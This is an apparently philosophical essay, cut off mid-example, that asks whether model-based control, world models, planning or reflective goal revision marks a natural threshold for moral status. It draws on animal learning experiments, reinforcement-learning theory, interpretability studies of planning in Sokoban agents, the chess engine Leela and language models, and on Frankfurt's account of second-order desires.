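Outcome devaluation is a test for desire. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet, and gave them another kind for free. They then took the lever away and used injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to make some rats averse to the pellets they had earned and others averse to the free ones. When they put the lever back, but delivered no pellets, the rats averse to the earned pellets pressed less than the others.

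The lever produced nothing in the final test, so the rats could not learn by trial and error that it now led to something nasty. Illness in general could not explain the difference, because all the rats had been ill. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad.

Adams found in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as if the food had not been devalued. So the same movement can start out as goal-directed and become a habit with more training. A theory that put the threshold for moral status at model-based control would therefore have to require only the capacity for such control, not its current use, because otherwise the driver would lose her moral status whenever she drove out of habit.

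### A mixture in each person

Daw and colleagues designed a task in which habit and prediction can lead to different choices. In each round, a person chooses between two symbols. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30%, and symbol B has the reverse odds. (The colours here are for illustration.) On either screen, the person chooses between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

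Suppose someone picks A, which usually leads to the pink screen, but this time gets the blue screen and wins. Someone acting from habit will tend to pick A again, because A led to a reward. Someone who uses a model will realise that B is more likely to lead to the blue screen. If the win raises the estimated chance of a payout there from 0.5 to 0.6, and the pink screen stays at 0.5, then A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

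The 17 participants played 201 rounds each, and their choices showed signs of both strategies. They tended to repeat a choice that had led to a win, but this tendency depended on whether the choice had led to the usual screen. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula in which the value of each opening choice is

$$Q=w\,Q_{\text{model-based}}+(1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}.$$

The median *w* was 0.39, and the middle half of the participants had values between 0.29 and 0.59. The mixture fitted the choices better overall than either strategy alone.

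We can apply the same formula to the rat. After devaluation, the model-free value of the lever is still 10 and the model-based value is 0, so before any relearning its estimated value is 10(1 − *w*). That is 10 for a *w* of 0, 5 for a *w* of 0.5, and 0 for a *w* of 1. A rat with the median human value would put it at 6.1. (This is only an illustration, since nobody measured *w* in these rats.)

No single value of *w* is the point at which the model starts to help in every choice. In a single choice, a small *w* can be useless, just as a little evidence was useless to the betting agent. If a second lever is worth 4, a rat that always picks the higher value keeps pressing the bad lever until *w* exceeds 0.6, but if the second lever is worth 8, the rat switches once *w* exceeds 0.2. Over many choices, with the second lever's value spread evenly between 0 and 10, the rat abandons the bad lever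 in a share *w* of them, so every increase in *w* helps.

The two strategies can still differ in kind even if a person or animal can mix them in any proportion. They differ in mechanism, because a model-based strategy needs a record of what leads to what, which the model-free one lacks. But the fitted weights count against the idea that people or animals divide into model-based and model-free groups. A threshold based on *w* would also be awkward because a drug could presumably move someone across it. *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior* reports that choices in this task were more model-based under L-DOPA, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, than under a placebo.

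### Is the division into two right?

Daw and colleagues assumed that *w* stayed constant over the whole session, but a person who used pure habit in some rounds and pure prediction in others could also get a *w* of 0.39. Moreover, *w* measures only the relative weight of the two strategies. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* instead fits a separate strength for each strategy, plus a tendency to repeat choices. In such a model, two people with the same balance could differ greatly in how strongly either strategy affects their choices.

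Daw and colleagues found some evidence in brain scans that model-based and model-free learning are blended. They looked at the ventral striatum, a region that neuroscientists associated with purely model-free learning. Its activity reflected both kinds of prediction, and people whose choices were more model-based also had more model-based activity there. Daw and colleagues concluded that the results "challenge the notion of a separate model-free learner", though they acknowledged that a scanner signal can combine activity from several sources.

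They also suggested that a model's predictions might help train habits. A system could then store a planner's recommendations and carry them out later without planning again. The driver's new route would become a habit of this kind after a few months. In one sense she would still be acting because of what she expects to bring about, since her expectations explain why she has this habit and not another, but by a devaluation test she would count as acting from habit.

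Some critics doubt that the apparently model-free choices are model-free. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* examines a rival account, in which people bundle actions into sequences and choose a whole sequence at once. Someone who won after "A, then the left-hand symbol" might repeat that sequence whichever screen appeared in between, and so appear to be acting from habit. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who received clearer instructions made mostly model-based choices in the task, which suggests that some of the apparent habit was confusion. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* argues more generally that current experiments sometimes fail to measure how far anyone uses either strategy, and calls for rethinking the assumptions behind the division.

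If the critics are right about the task, *w* is a poor measure of how model-based a person is, but storing a value would still differ from predicting an outcome. Some systems do something in between, which is a more serious problem for the claim that there is a natural break.

### The successor representation

Instead of storing the value of each situation, or a full model of what leads to what, a system can store which situations it expects to visit later. This is the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For each pair of states *s* and *s*′, the system stores

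$$M(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s')\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right],$$

the number of times it expects to be in *s*′ if it starts in *s* and behaves as usual. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. The value of a state is then

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,R(s'),$$

where *R*(*s*′) is the reward in *s*′. When a reward changes, the system only has to put the new number into this sum. As *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* points out, revaluation is then fast, as in model-based learning, even though the system can learn *M* by a model-free method. It doesn't have to simulate anything step by step.

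*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experimental design that shows where this shortcut fails. In a game with two routes, a red door leads to a hall and then an attic, where you get £10, and a blue door leads to a yard and then a cellar, where you get £1. After learning this, you play more rounds that all start in the hall or the yard, so you never go through the doors. In one version of the game, the payments have swapped, so that the attic pays £1 and the cellar £10. In the other, the routes have swapped, so that the hall leads to the cellar and the yard to the attic. When you then have to choose a door, blue is the right choice in both versions.

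The table gives the value that three kinds of learner would put on each door, ignoring discounting:

| Learner | Payments swapped: red / blue | Routes swapped: red / blue |
|---|---|---|
| Stores values | 10 / 1 | 10 / 1 |
| Stores expected future states | 1 / 10 | 10 / 1 |
| Stores what leads to what | 1 / 10 | 1 / 10 |

The successor learner adapts when the payments swap, because it has stored that the red door eventually leads to the attic and has learned that the attic now pays £1. When the routes swap, it updates what it expects after the hall, but its entry for the red door still lists the attic.

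There is evidence that people sometimes behave like this. Ida Momennejad and colleagues found in 2017 that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, we would expect difficulty with changed routes or policies if behaviour is based on a successor representation. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because a fully model-based learner would show the same pattern if it learned more slowly about routes than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* therefore compares the choices of 130 low-risk drinkers with simulations of both successor learners and a model-based learner whose learning rate is 0.9 for rewards and only 0.3 for routes.

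The successor representation weakens the case for a break between habit and model-based control, even if it is only a possible account of what brains do. The devaluation experiments change only the value of the food, and a successor learner passes that test as easily as a model-based one. So the experiments show that rats do more than repeat what was rewarded, but not that they have a full model of what leads to what. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes research suggesting that brains may make flexible, seemingly model-based choices with the same sort of computation that model-free learning uses.

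It isn't obvious on which side of the boundary a successor learner belongs. It represents what its behaviour will lead to, which seems to be what mattered about acting for the sake of an outcome, but it can't recombine the steps on the way there. The discount factor also makes its foresight a matter of degree. If *T* contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the system's usual behaviour, then, as *Reward Bases* explains,

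$$M=I+\gamma T+\gamma^{2}T^{2}+\cdots,$$

where *I* stands for the present state. When γ is 0, only the present is left. As γ rises, the future gradually comes in.

### A theorem about general agents

The computer scientist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because the world is its own best model. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under their assumptions, any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

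They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see the current state and eventually get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their effects don't change over time. It takes a goal as an instruction and always responds the same way to the same goal and history. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "get to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth*, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent (its regret). With a δ of 0.2, it has at least a 40% chance of achieving any goal that the best agent would achieve 50% of the time.

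Suppose a sticky door opens 30% of the time when an agent pushes it. We don't know this figure and can only watch what the agent does. We let the agent press a red or a blue button and then push the door ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. When *k* is 2, red has a 38% chance of success, so a perfect agent presses blue. When *k* is 3, red has a 65% chance, so it presses red. We can infer from this switch that the door opens about three times in ten.

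An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much if its failure rate is low. If $P$ is the true probability that an action has a certain result, and $\hat P$ is our estimate from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with a true probability of 0.5, the maximum error is:

| Goal depth *n* | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
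| 21 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

(Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push adds two steps, going to the door and getting a result, and the button adds one more.) So even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must have learned a good deal if it can maintain that level on very long sequences of sub-goals.

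Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's conditions rule out. However, these agents had explicit models from the start, which the method had no access to. The experiment shows that one can recover a model from behaviour, but it doesn't show that agents trained without a model come to have one.

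### A break at depth one?

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results put no limits on the probabilities. If an agent with two levers always pulls the left one to open a door, the left lever is at least as likely to work as the right. The chances could be 90% and 10%, 2% and 1%, or equal, and the agent can make the best choice every time without knowing any of these numbers.

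The break at depth one looks natural, since depth comes in whole numbers and nobody chose depth one as the place where choices stop revealing probabilities, but it is less sharp than it seems because the failure rate can vary smoothly. Richens and colleagues count an agent as "myopic" if it is competent at immediate goals and has a failure rate of 1 for everything longer. Suppose that rate falls gradually for goals of depth 101. At first, the formula guarantees nothing useful. For an event with a true probability of 0.5, it guarantees an error below 0.5 only when the agent does at least 2% as well as the best possible one. The guaranteed error then shrinks steadily, so no point stands out as the one where the agent acquires a model.

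The break also depends on what we count as a model. An agent that always knows which action is best for an immediate result knows a great deal about its environment. With 20 states, there are about a million possible sets of target states, and the agent has to know the best action for each set from every state. It can rank actions without knowing how likely each is to reach the target, and one might reasonably call that ranking a crude model. The term is also used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to anything from video generators to systems that predict observations and actions together.

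Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below 0.5. That limit comes from the either-or tasks in the proof, so it is not a natural threshold. An agent that chooses between two tasks by tossing a coin does at least half as well as the best possible agent, but nothing can be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that choices between only two sequences of sub-goals are enough to recover the probabilities.

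His extension covers agents that cannot fully see their environment. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, its choices still reveal the probabilities, because its goals are about the real states. After choosing a task, such an agent can do no better than act at random, and it may achieve its goal without realising it. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern only what the agent can observe, and that it might fail if slow success counted for less than quick success.

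*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that an agent competent at everything is generally unattainable in a big world. Real agents are good at some things and not others, so their behaviour may determine some parts of a model closely and others hardly at all. That makes having a world model even more a matter of degree. By contrast, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) takes the theorem to establish that general-purpose agents need world models, and gives this as a reason to build them for language models.

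### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that a model is encoded in an agent's policy, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. This matters for the proposed boundary because a machine could satisfy the theorem just by looking up the right action for every goal and history in an enormous table. We could recover a model of the environment from its choices, though it never predicts anything. Similarly, anyone who has *M* and a γ above 0 can calculate *T* from the successor representation, but the successor learner doesn't use *T* to work out that the red door now leads to the cellar.

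Adlam and colleagues reply that such a table would be impossibly large in any complex environment, so a successful agent must represent how the features of its situation affect the value of its actions. They are probably right about real agents. A table needs about a thousand entries for 10 yes-or-no features and about a billion billion for 60. But this makes the need for a model a matter of scale, because there is no number of features at which a table becomes impossible in principle. And a compact rule such as "rain makes walking worse" still does not predict what would happen on the walk. The theorem that Adlam and colleagues cite therefore supports their requirement that an agent have a model, but not their further requirement that it use the model to compare the outcomes of different actions.

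Behaviour alone can't show whether a system meets that further demand, at least in the settings the theorem covers, because the machine with the table could make exactly the same choices as one that looks ahead. Telling them apart requires knowing what happens inside the system between receiving a goal and acting on it.

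## Does internal planning begin at a definite point?

A machine is planning if it works out where its moves will lead before it makes them, but not if it just looks them up in a table. The puzzle game Sokoban is well suited to studying this difference. You push boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. You can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and good players work out where the boxes will go before they touch any of them.

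Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a system as planning if it meets three conditions:

- It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

Research on people uses a similar definition. For example, *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes planning as mentally simulating future actions and their consequences to make a decision.

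Researchers can test for each condition by looking inside a system for a representation of its future actions, watching whether it drops or repairs bad plans, and altering a plan to see whether the system's behaviour changes. The last test is the most important, because a system might contain information about its future actions without using it.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, preferred to judge planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to think. They also questioned whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. It probably shouldn't for someone who just wants a good Sokoban player. But systems can meet these behavioural criteria to different degrees, so a natural break in planning is more likely to lie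 in the mechanism.

### Is the first step of look-ahead a break?

Planning depth is the number of steps a system looks ahead. No system can look half a step ahead, so the change from zero steps to one might seem to be a natural threshold.

The number at which planning depth starts is partly a convention. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people traced a path through a grid, collecting "gems" without crossing the same point twice. The paper assigns a depth of 1 to always going to the nearest gem, and the hardest puzzles require a depth of 8. One could just as well assign the nearest-gem strategy a depth of 0, since it doesn't compare any sequences of moves. The difference between considering one gem and considering two is real under either convention, but the choice of convention determines the number at which planning begins.

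There is a bigger problem. Depth is a whole number in any single decision, but a system can look ahead in some decisions and not in others. Suppose that a system looks one move ahead with probability *q*, then another with probability *q*, and so on until it stops. Its average depth is

$$\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is about 0.01 when *q* is 1%, 1 when *q* is 50%, and about 5 when *q* is 83%. The average rises smoothly from zero. At *q* = 1%, the system plans in one decision out of a hundred and otherwise acts without looking ahead at all. It has something that a system with a *q* of zero lacks, but so did the clockwork mouse that adapted to the cheese on one trial in a thousand.

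Look-ahead can also be partial within a single decision. A system might consider only two of its ten options, predict their results badly, or give its predictions very little weight when it chooses. None of these quantities has a natural minimum above zero.

Still, if a little planning were useless or hard to learn, each real system might plan either a lot or not at all. To find out, we need to look at systems that learned to plan without a built-in planner.

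### A Sokoban player with no built-in planner

Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a procedure for planning. The network runs its internal state through the same layers several times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of the test puzzles, compared with 84% for a rival network with a built-in way to simulate the future. It had trained only on puzzles with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on puzzles with seven.

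When Guez and colleagues made the network stand still for a few steps at the start of a Sokoban puzzle, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty puzzles. A simpler network did not benefit from the extra time. This suggests that the first network was planning while it waited, but behaviour alone can't rule out other explanations.

So Bush and colleagues looked inside a network of the same kind using probes, which are simple programs that learn to predict something from a network's internal activity. For every square of the board, a probe predicted in which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box off that square. Given the activity for a 3-by-3 patch of the board, the probe scored about 0.93 for each direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Given only the patch itself, it scored about 0.4. The network's activity contained much information about pushes it had not yet made.

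Drawn on the board as arrows, these predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over the first few steps, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles, the network at first routes two boxes to the same target, then sends one of them elsewhere. When Bush and colleagues blocked a route with a new wall, the network found a detour. When they removed a wall to open up a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the long way round. (These are individual examples, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.)

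To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. The agent normally took the short path. They then changed the network's activity to represent the agent never stepping on the short path and starting along the long one. The agent solved the puzzle by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes of the same size. In a similar test with a short and a long route for a box, the changes worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

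In another set of puzzles, there is a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another box next to a target at the entrance. Pushing the box at the entrance straight onto its target fills that target but blocks the corridor. With a corridor 2 squares long, the agent avoided this mistake in at least half the puzzles without extra time. To do as well, it needed one extra step of thinking for a corridor of 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. The agent looks further ahead when it has more time, as one would expect if it extends its plan a bit at a time.

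The agent even learned to give itself more time to plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that it sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles, presumably because the extra time made them unnecessary.

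### Does the network compare plans?

It is less clear whether the network evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one, where searching means generating several plans, predicting how well each would turn out and picking the best. They found strong evidence of a plan. A probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance, and changing the represented direction of a box often changed where the agent pushed it. But they found no sign that the network holds several plans at once and compares them. They looked for a representation of how good each plan was and could not find one. Extra thinking time was also no more useful on puzzles where a standard search algorithm has to examine more positions.

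Taufeeque and colleagues have low confidence in this negative result and say the network might search in some way they did not test for. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the plan to particular channels in the network's hidden state, which makes it easier to study how the network builds a plan.

The disagreement is partly about what "evaluate" means. Someone who packs a suitcase, finds that the lid won't close and takes out a jumper has noticed a problem and fixed it without comparing two ways of packing. The Sokoban network seems to do at least this much when it reroutes a box. That counts as planning if repairing a single plan is enough, but it may not if planning requires comparing rival plans. Anyone who puts a moral threshold at planning has to choose between these definitions and can't use the experiments to do it.

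### Did planning appear suddenly?

Bush and colleagues trained their network for 250 million steps, saved a copy after every million steps for the first 50 million, and trained new probes on each copy. The plan representations mostly formed early on, but they were slightly better in the finished network than at 50 million steps. Copies with better plan representations gained more from extra thinking time. According to Bush and colleagues, the network reliably benefited from that time only once the representations were sufficiently developed.

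In the training runs of Taufeeque and colleagues, most of the benefit of thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps. On hard puzzles, the benefit then grew slowly until about 200 million steps and levelled off. On medium puzzles, it slowly shrank, perhaps because the network got better at timing its own pauses.

This looks like fast growth followed by slow refinement, rather than a jump. It also resembles the networks that learned clock arithmetic, whose mechanism developed for some time before it improved their performance. But these scores are averages over many puzzles, and the network may have learned individual skills, such as avoiding blocking corridors and rerouting boxes, quite suddenly at different times. So the evidence counts against a single moment at which planning began, but does little to show whether there were smaller jumps.

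### Look-ahead in chess

In a chess network, by contrast, look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the part of the chess engine Leela that proposes moves. In positions where Leela finds a single best line of play, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the network's activity on squares involved in future moves also had an unusually large effect on Leela's choice.

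Jenner and colleagues chose positions that are hard to play well without looking ahead, so their results don't show how often Leela looks ahead. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. We therefore can't describe Leela's look-ahead with a single planning depth, such as two or seven moves.

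Leela can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, to see whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overruled. It concludes that "learned priors", roughly the network's ingrained preferences for certain kinds of move, override the look-ahead. A human player might likewise see that giving up her queen wins and still not dare to do it. In such positions, the planning machinery runs but doesn't decide the move. If planning is what gives a being moral status, is it enough to have this machinery, or must it also determine what the being does?

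### Rhymes and small words

Language models produce text one token at a time and may not need to look further ahead than the next one. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found that the model represented the rhyming word internally before writing it. Altering this representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

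In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) propose a stricter test for planning than whether a probe can predict a model's future output. They point out that a probe could easily do this for a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though counting takes no planning. They therefore require that a plan for a word cause the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose suitable words leading up to it (backward planning).

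In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", but only because the word after it will be "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The two smallest always chose "a". The largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and performance rose smoothly across the sizes in between.

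The middle-sized models are the most informative. They often failed, yet they had internal features for words like "accountant" that pushed them towards "an". When Hanna and Ameisen made these features five times stronger, the models did much better. Without this boost, far fewer of these features were active on the examples the models got wrong than on the ones they got right. These models seem to have the beginnings of a planning mechanism, but it is too weak or too rarely active to be reliable.

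The results for rhyme were mostly negative. The largest model found a proper rhyme for about 60% of first lines. When Hanna and Ameisen steered it towards a different rhyme, it produced the new one about 40% of the time, so it was planning forward. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme prepared for it no better than the original words had. It mostly wrote the line and looked for a rhyme only near the end, although there were signs that it sometimes prepared for a short phrase, such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even this model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

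Two other papers also suggest that planning grows gradually with model size. *What's the plan?* (2026) finds signs of planning in even the smallest language models it tests, though these signs are weaker than in larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) measures how much better a probe can predict a coming rhyme from the line break than from the start of the next line. In Google's Gemma-3 models, this advantage grows from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The paper describes this as consistent with planning being an emergent property of larger models. However, the advantage is already positive in the smallest model and rises steadily, as we would also expect if planning had no starting point in this range.

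Hanna and Ameisen think that language models acquire planning piecemeal. A model may learn to plan ahead to "accountant" when choosing "an", but not to plan a rhyme, because choosing the right article matters more for predicting ordinary text. There may then be no single answer to whether a model plans.

These are all fairly small models, so we can't infer from the results how far ahead the strongest models of 2026 look. The results also don't cover the plans that language models write down before they act. Someone who plans a holiday with pencil and paper is surely planning, and it would be odd to count a machine's plans only when it doesn't write them down.

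### How far ahead people look

Much of the evidence on human planning depth comes from a version of four-in-a-row on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square. The game is easy to learn, but it has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*.

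In 2023 Bas van Opheusden and colleagues modelled people's moves in this game as the result of a search through possible continuations. The search expands one position at a time by considering every legal move from it, and a "stopping parameter" controls how long the search lasts. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* bases a simulated expert on this model. The expert expands 636 positions per move, the average estimated from people who had played for hours, and searches about five moves deep.

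A planning depth of five means that the search follows a few promising lines five moves deep and ignores nearly everything else. From an empty board, there are 36 possible first moves, then 35 replies, then 34 moves after that. A complete search five moves deep would expand about 1.5 million positions, and 636 is roughly 0.04% of that. A computer that searched every line to that depth would have the same planning depth as these players but would do over two thousand times as much planning.

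The estimate also depends on the model, because researchers have to infer people's plans from their moves. Still, human planning seems adjustable in much the same way as the Sokoban network's. *People use fast and flat simulation* models people new to a game as an "Intuitive Gamer" that searches less deeply and judges positions more crudely than the paper's expert. With a few days of practice, the same person could presumably come closer to the expert.

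### When planning pays

There may be a sharper break in how *useful* planning is. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated encounters between predators and prey that hunt and flee by sight. Planning gave a significant advantage only on land. Animals can see much further through air than through water, which gives them the information they need to plan. The advantage was greatest in habitats like savanna, where open ground alternates with cover.

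That is evidence about where planning is useful, and it doesn't show that land animals have a capacity that fish lack. An animal doesn't gain the ability to plan just by moving somewhere planning would help it, and a fish that could plan would still have that ability in murky water where planning didn't help.

The usefulness of planning also jumps at different depths for different tasks. In a gem puzzle that requires looking five gems ahead, looking four ahead is no better than looking one ahead if both lead to a dead end, so success jumps at five. But across a set with equal numbers of puzzles requiring each depth from one to eight, each extra gem of look-ahead solves another eighth of the puzzles, so no step helps more than another.

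A sharp difference in how useful planning is across habitats could still *cause* a gap in animals' capacity to plan. If planning uses energy and helps only on land, natural selection might leave some animals with a lot of this capacity and others with almost none. But that gap would depend on which habitats happen to exist.

### What kind of break is it?

Among artificial networks, there is no clear gap between those that plan and those that don't. The middle-sized Qwen-3 models fall in between, with planning features that only sometimes work. No one found a sudden jump in planning during the Sokoban network's training or as language models got larger.

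Someone could instead say that planning begins where "it follows a plan" explains a system better than "it follows a collection of rules of thumb", but that point may depend on what we want to know. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the Sokoban network may refine its plan by using rules of thumb. If so, both descriptions are true of it, and which one is better depends on whether we want to predict its next push or explain how it chose the route.

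That leaves a difference in mechanism, for which the evidence is good. The Sokoban network has an internal representation of what it will do later, and changing this representation changes what it does. A system that only looks up its moves has no such representation. This difference also explains, among other things, why the network benefits from standing still. But the mechanism can be weak, as in the middle-sized language models, or be overridden by other influences, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles. So a theorist who puts the threshold for moral status at planning would be relying on a real difference, but would still have to decide how often a being must plan, in which tasks, and how much its plans must affect what it does.

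## Is the ability to revise one's own goals a break?

The Sokoban network can reroute a box when its plan fails, but nobody has found any sign that it can evaluate the goal of pushing boxes. People can question almost any of their goals, and they sometimes change them as a result, as when someone gives up smoking or leaves the priesthood. This ability to represent, assess and change one's own goals is called reflective goal revision. It is a more demanding candidate for a natural break than a world model or planning, and it has famous defenders.

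### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" that people differ from other creatures in the structure of their wills. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette, and a second-order desire is a desire about a desire, such as the wish not to want cigarettes. According to Frankfurt, a person must have *second-order volitions*, which means wanting a particular desire to move you to act. He imagined a doctor who has a second-order desire without a second-order volition, because he wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients but has no wish to take the drug.

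Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton". It may be clever about getting what it wants, and its desires may conflict, but it doesn't care which of them it acts on. He put all non-human animals and young children in this class, along with some adults.

Christine Korsgaard describes a similar difference in her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*. A lower animal's attention is fixed on the world, she says, and its desires are its will. A human being can step back from an impulse and look at it. The impulse then no longer dominates her, and she has to ask whether it gives her a reason to act. Korsgaard thinks no person can really be a wanton, because even someone who does whatever she feels like from one minute to the next is following a principle of sorts when she treats her latest desire as a reason.

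In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), Korsgaard argues that being moved by the thought that you ought to do something differs from other motivation in form, not merely in content. A chimpanzee might share its food as generously as a person who shares because she thinks she should, but making the chimpanzee more generous would bring it no closer to sharing because it thinks it should.

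The best reason to expect a natural break here is that first-order desires, however many a creature has, don't add up to a desire about a desire.

Pomona College's lecture notes on Frankfurt raise the question of why we should stop at the second order. Someone might wish he were less ashamed of his desires, and then wonder whether that wish is cowardly. The natural reply is that the first step up is special because it is where a creature becomes able to have attitudes towards its own desires. MIT's lecture notes (2010) describe Frankfurt's definition of a person as "a bit stipulative", since we would surely still call an adult with no second-order volitions a person. That is a fair objection to his use of the word "person", but there could still be a real difference in structure between creatures with and without such volitions.

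### Which grade of agency is enough?

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* places a third grade, rational agency, above intentional and reflective agency. A reflective agent can accept or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions, while a rational agent can also consider whether they are justified and adopt principles as rules of conduct.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* says that any of these grades "could plausibly suffice" for moral status, even without consciousness, but doesn't choose between them. Intentional agency might be enough because frustrating a being's desires can harm it whether or not it feels anything. Reflection adds new interests, such as preferences about how one relates to others, and makes a being's desires its own in a new sense. Rational agents can make agreements with one another, and on some views we owe them a kind of respect that goes beyond compassion.

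The boundaries between the grades of agency are less sharp than they look. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* says that beings can have each capacity to different degrees, and that many animals have limited forms of all three. Frankfurt and Korsgaard would deny that animals have even a limited capacity for reflection. A reflective agent in this sense also need not be able to revise its goals. It might endorse the same goals all its life, or reject one and be unable to give it up.

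### Four cases

The structural argument for a natural break is that a system either has states about its own goals that can change those goals, or it doesn't. If that is right, the break is a difference in mechanism, so no one has to choose a numerical cutoff.

Suppose that a second controller turns a thermostat's dial down from 20 degrees to 17 whenever electricity gets expensive. The controller has an internal state that matches the dial's setting, and it can change that setting. One could object that a state that merely varies with the thermostat's goal isn't thereby *about* that goal. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the same point about language models, and compares introspection to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. That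 is a real yes-or-no difference, and it might exclude the controller. But an engineer could presumably make the controller's software reflective in an afternoon, and nobody would think that this gave the thermostat moral status.

Next, consider a delivery robot that learns by scoring its trips. Speed counts for a share *w* of the score and care for the rest. Each week the robot compares the share of parcels it broke, *b*, with a limit of 2%, and adjusts the weight:

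$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta\,(b-0.02).$$

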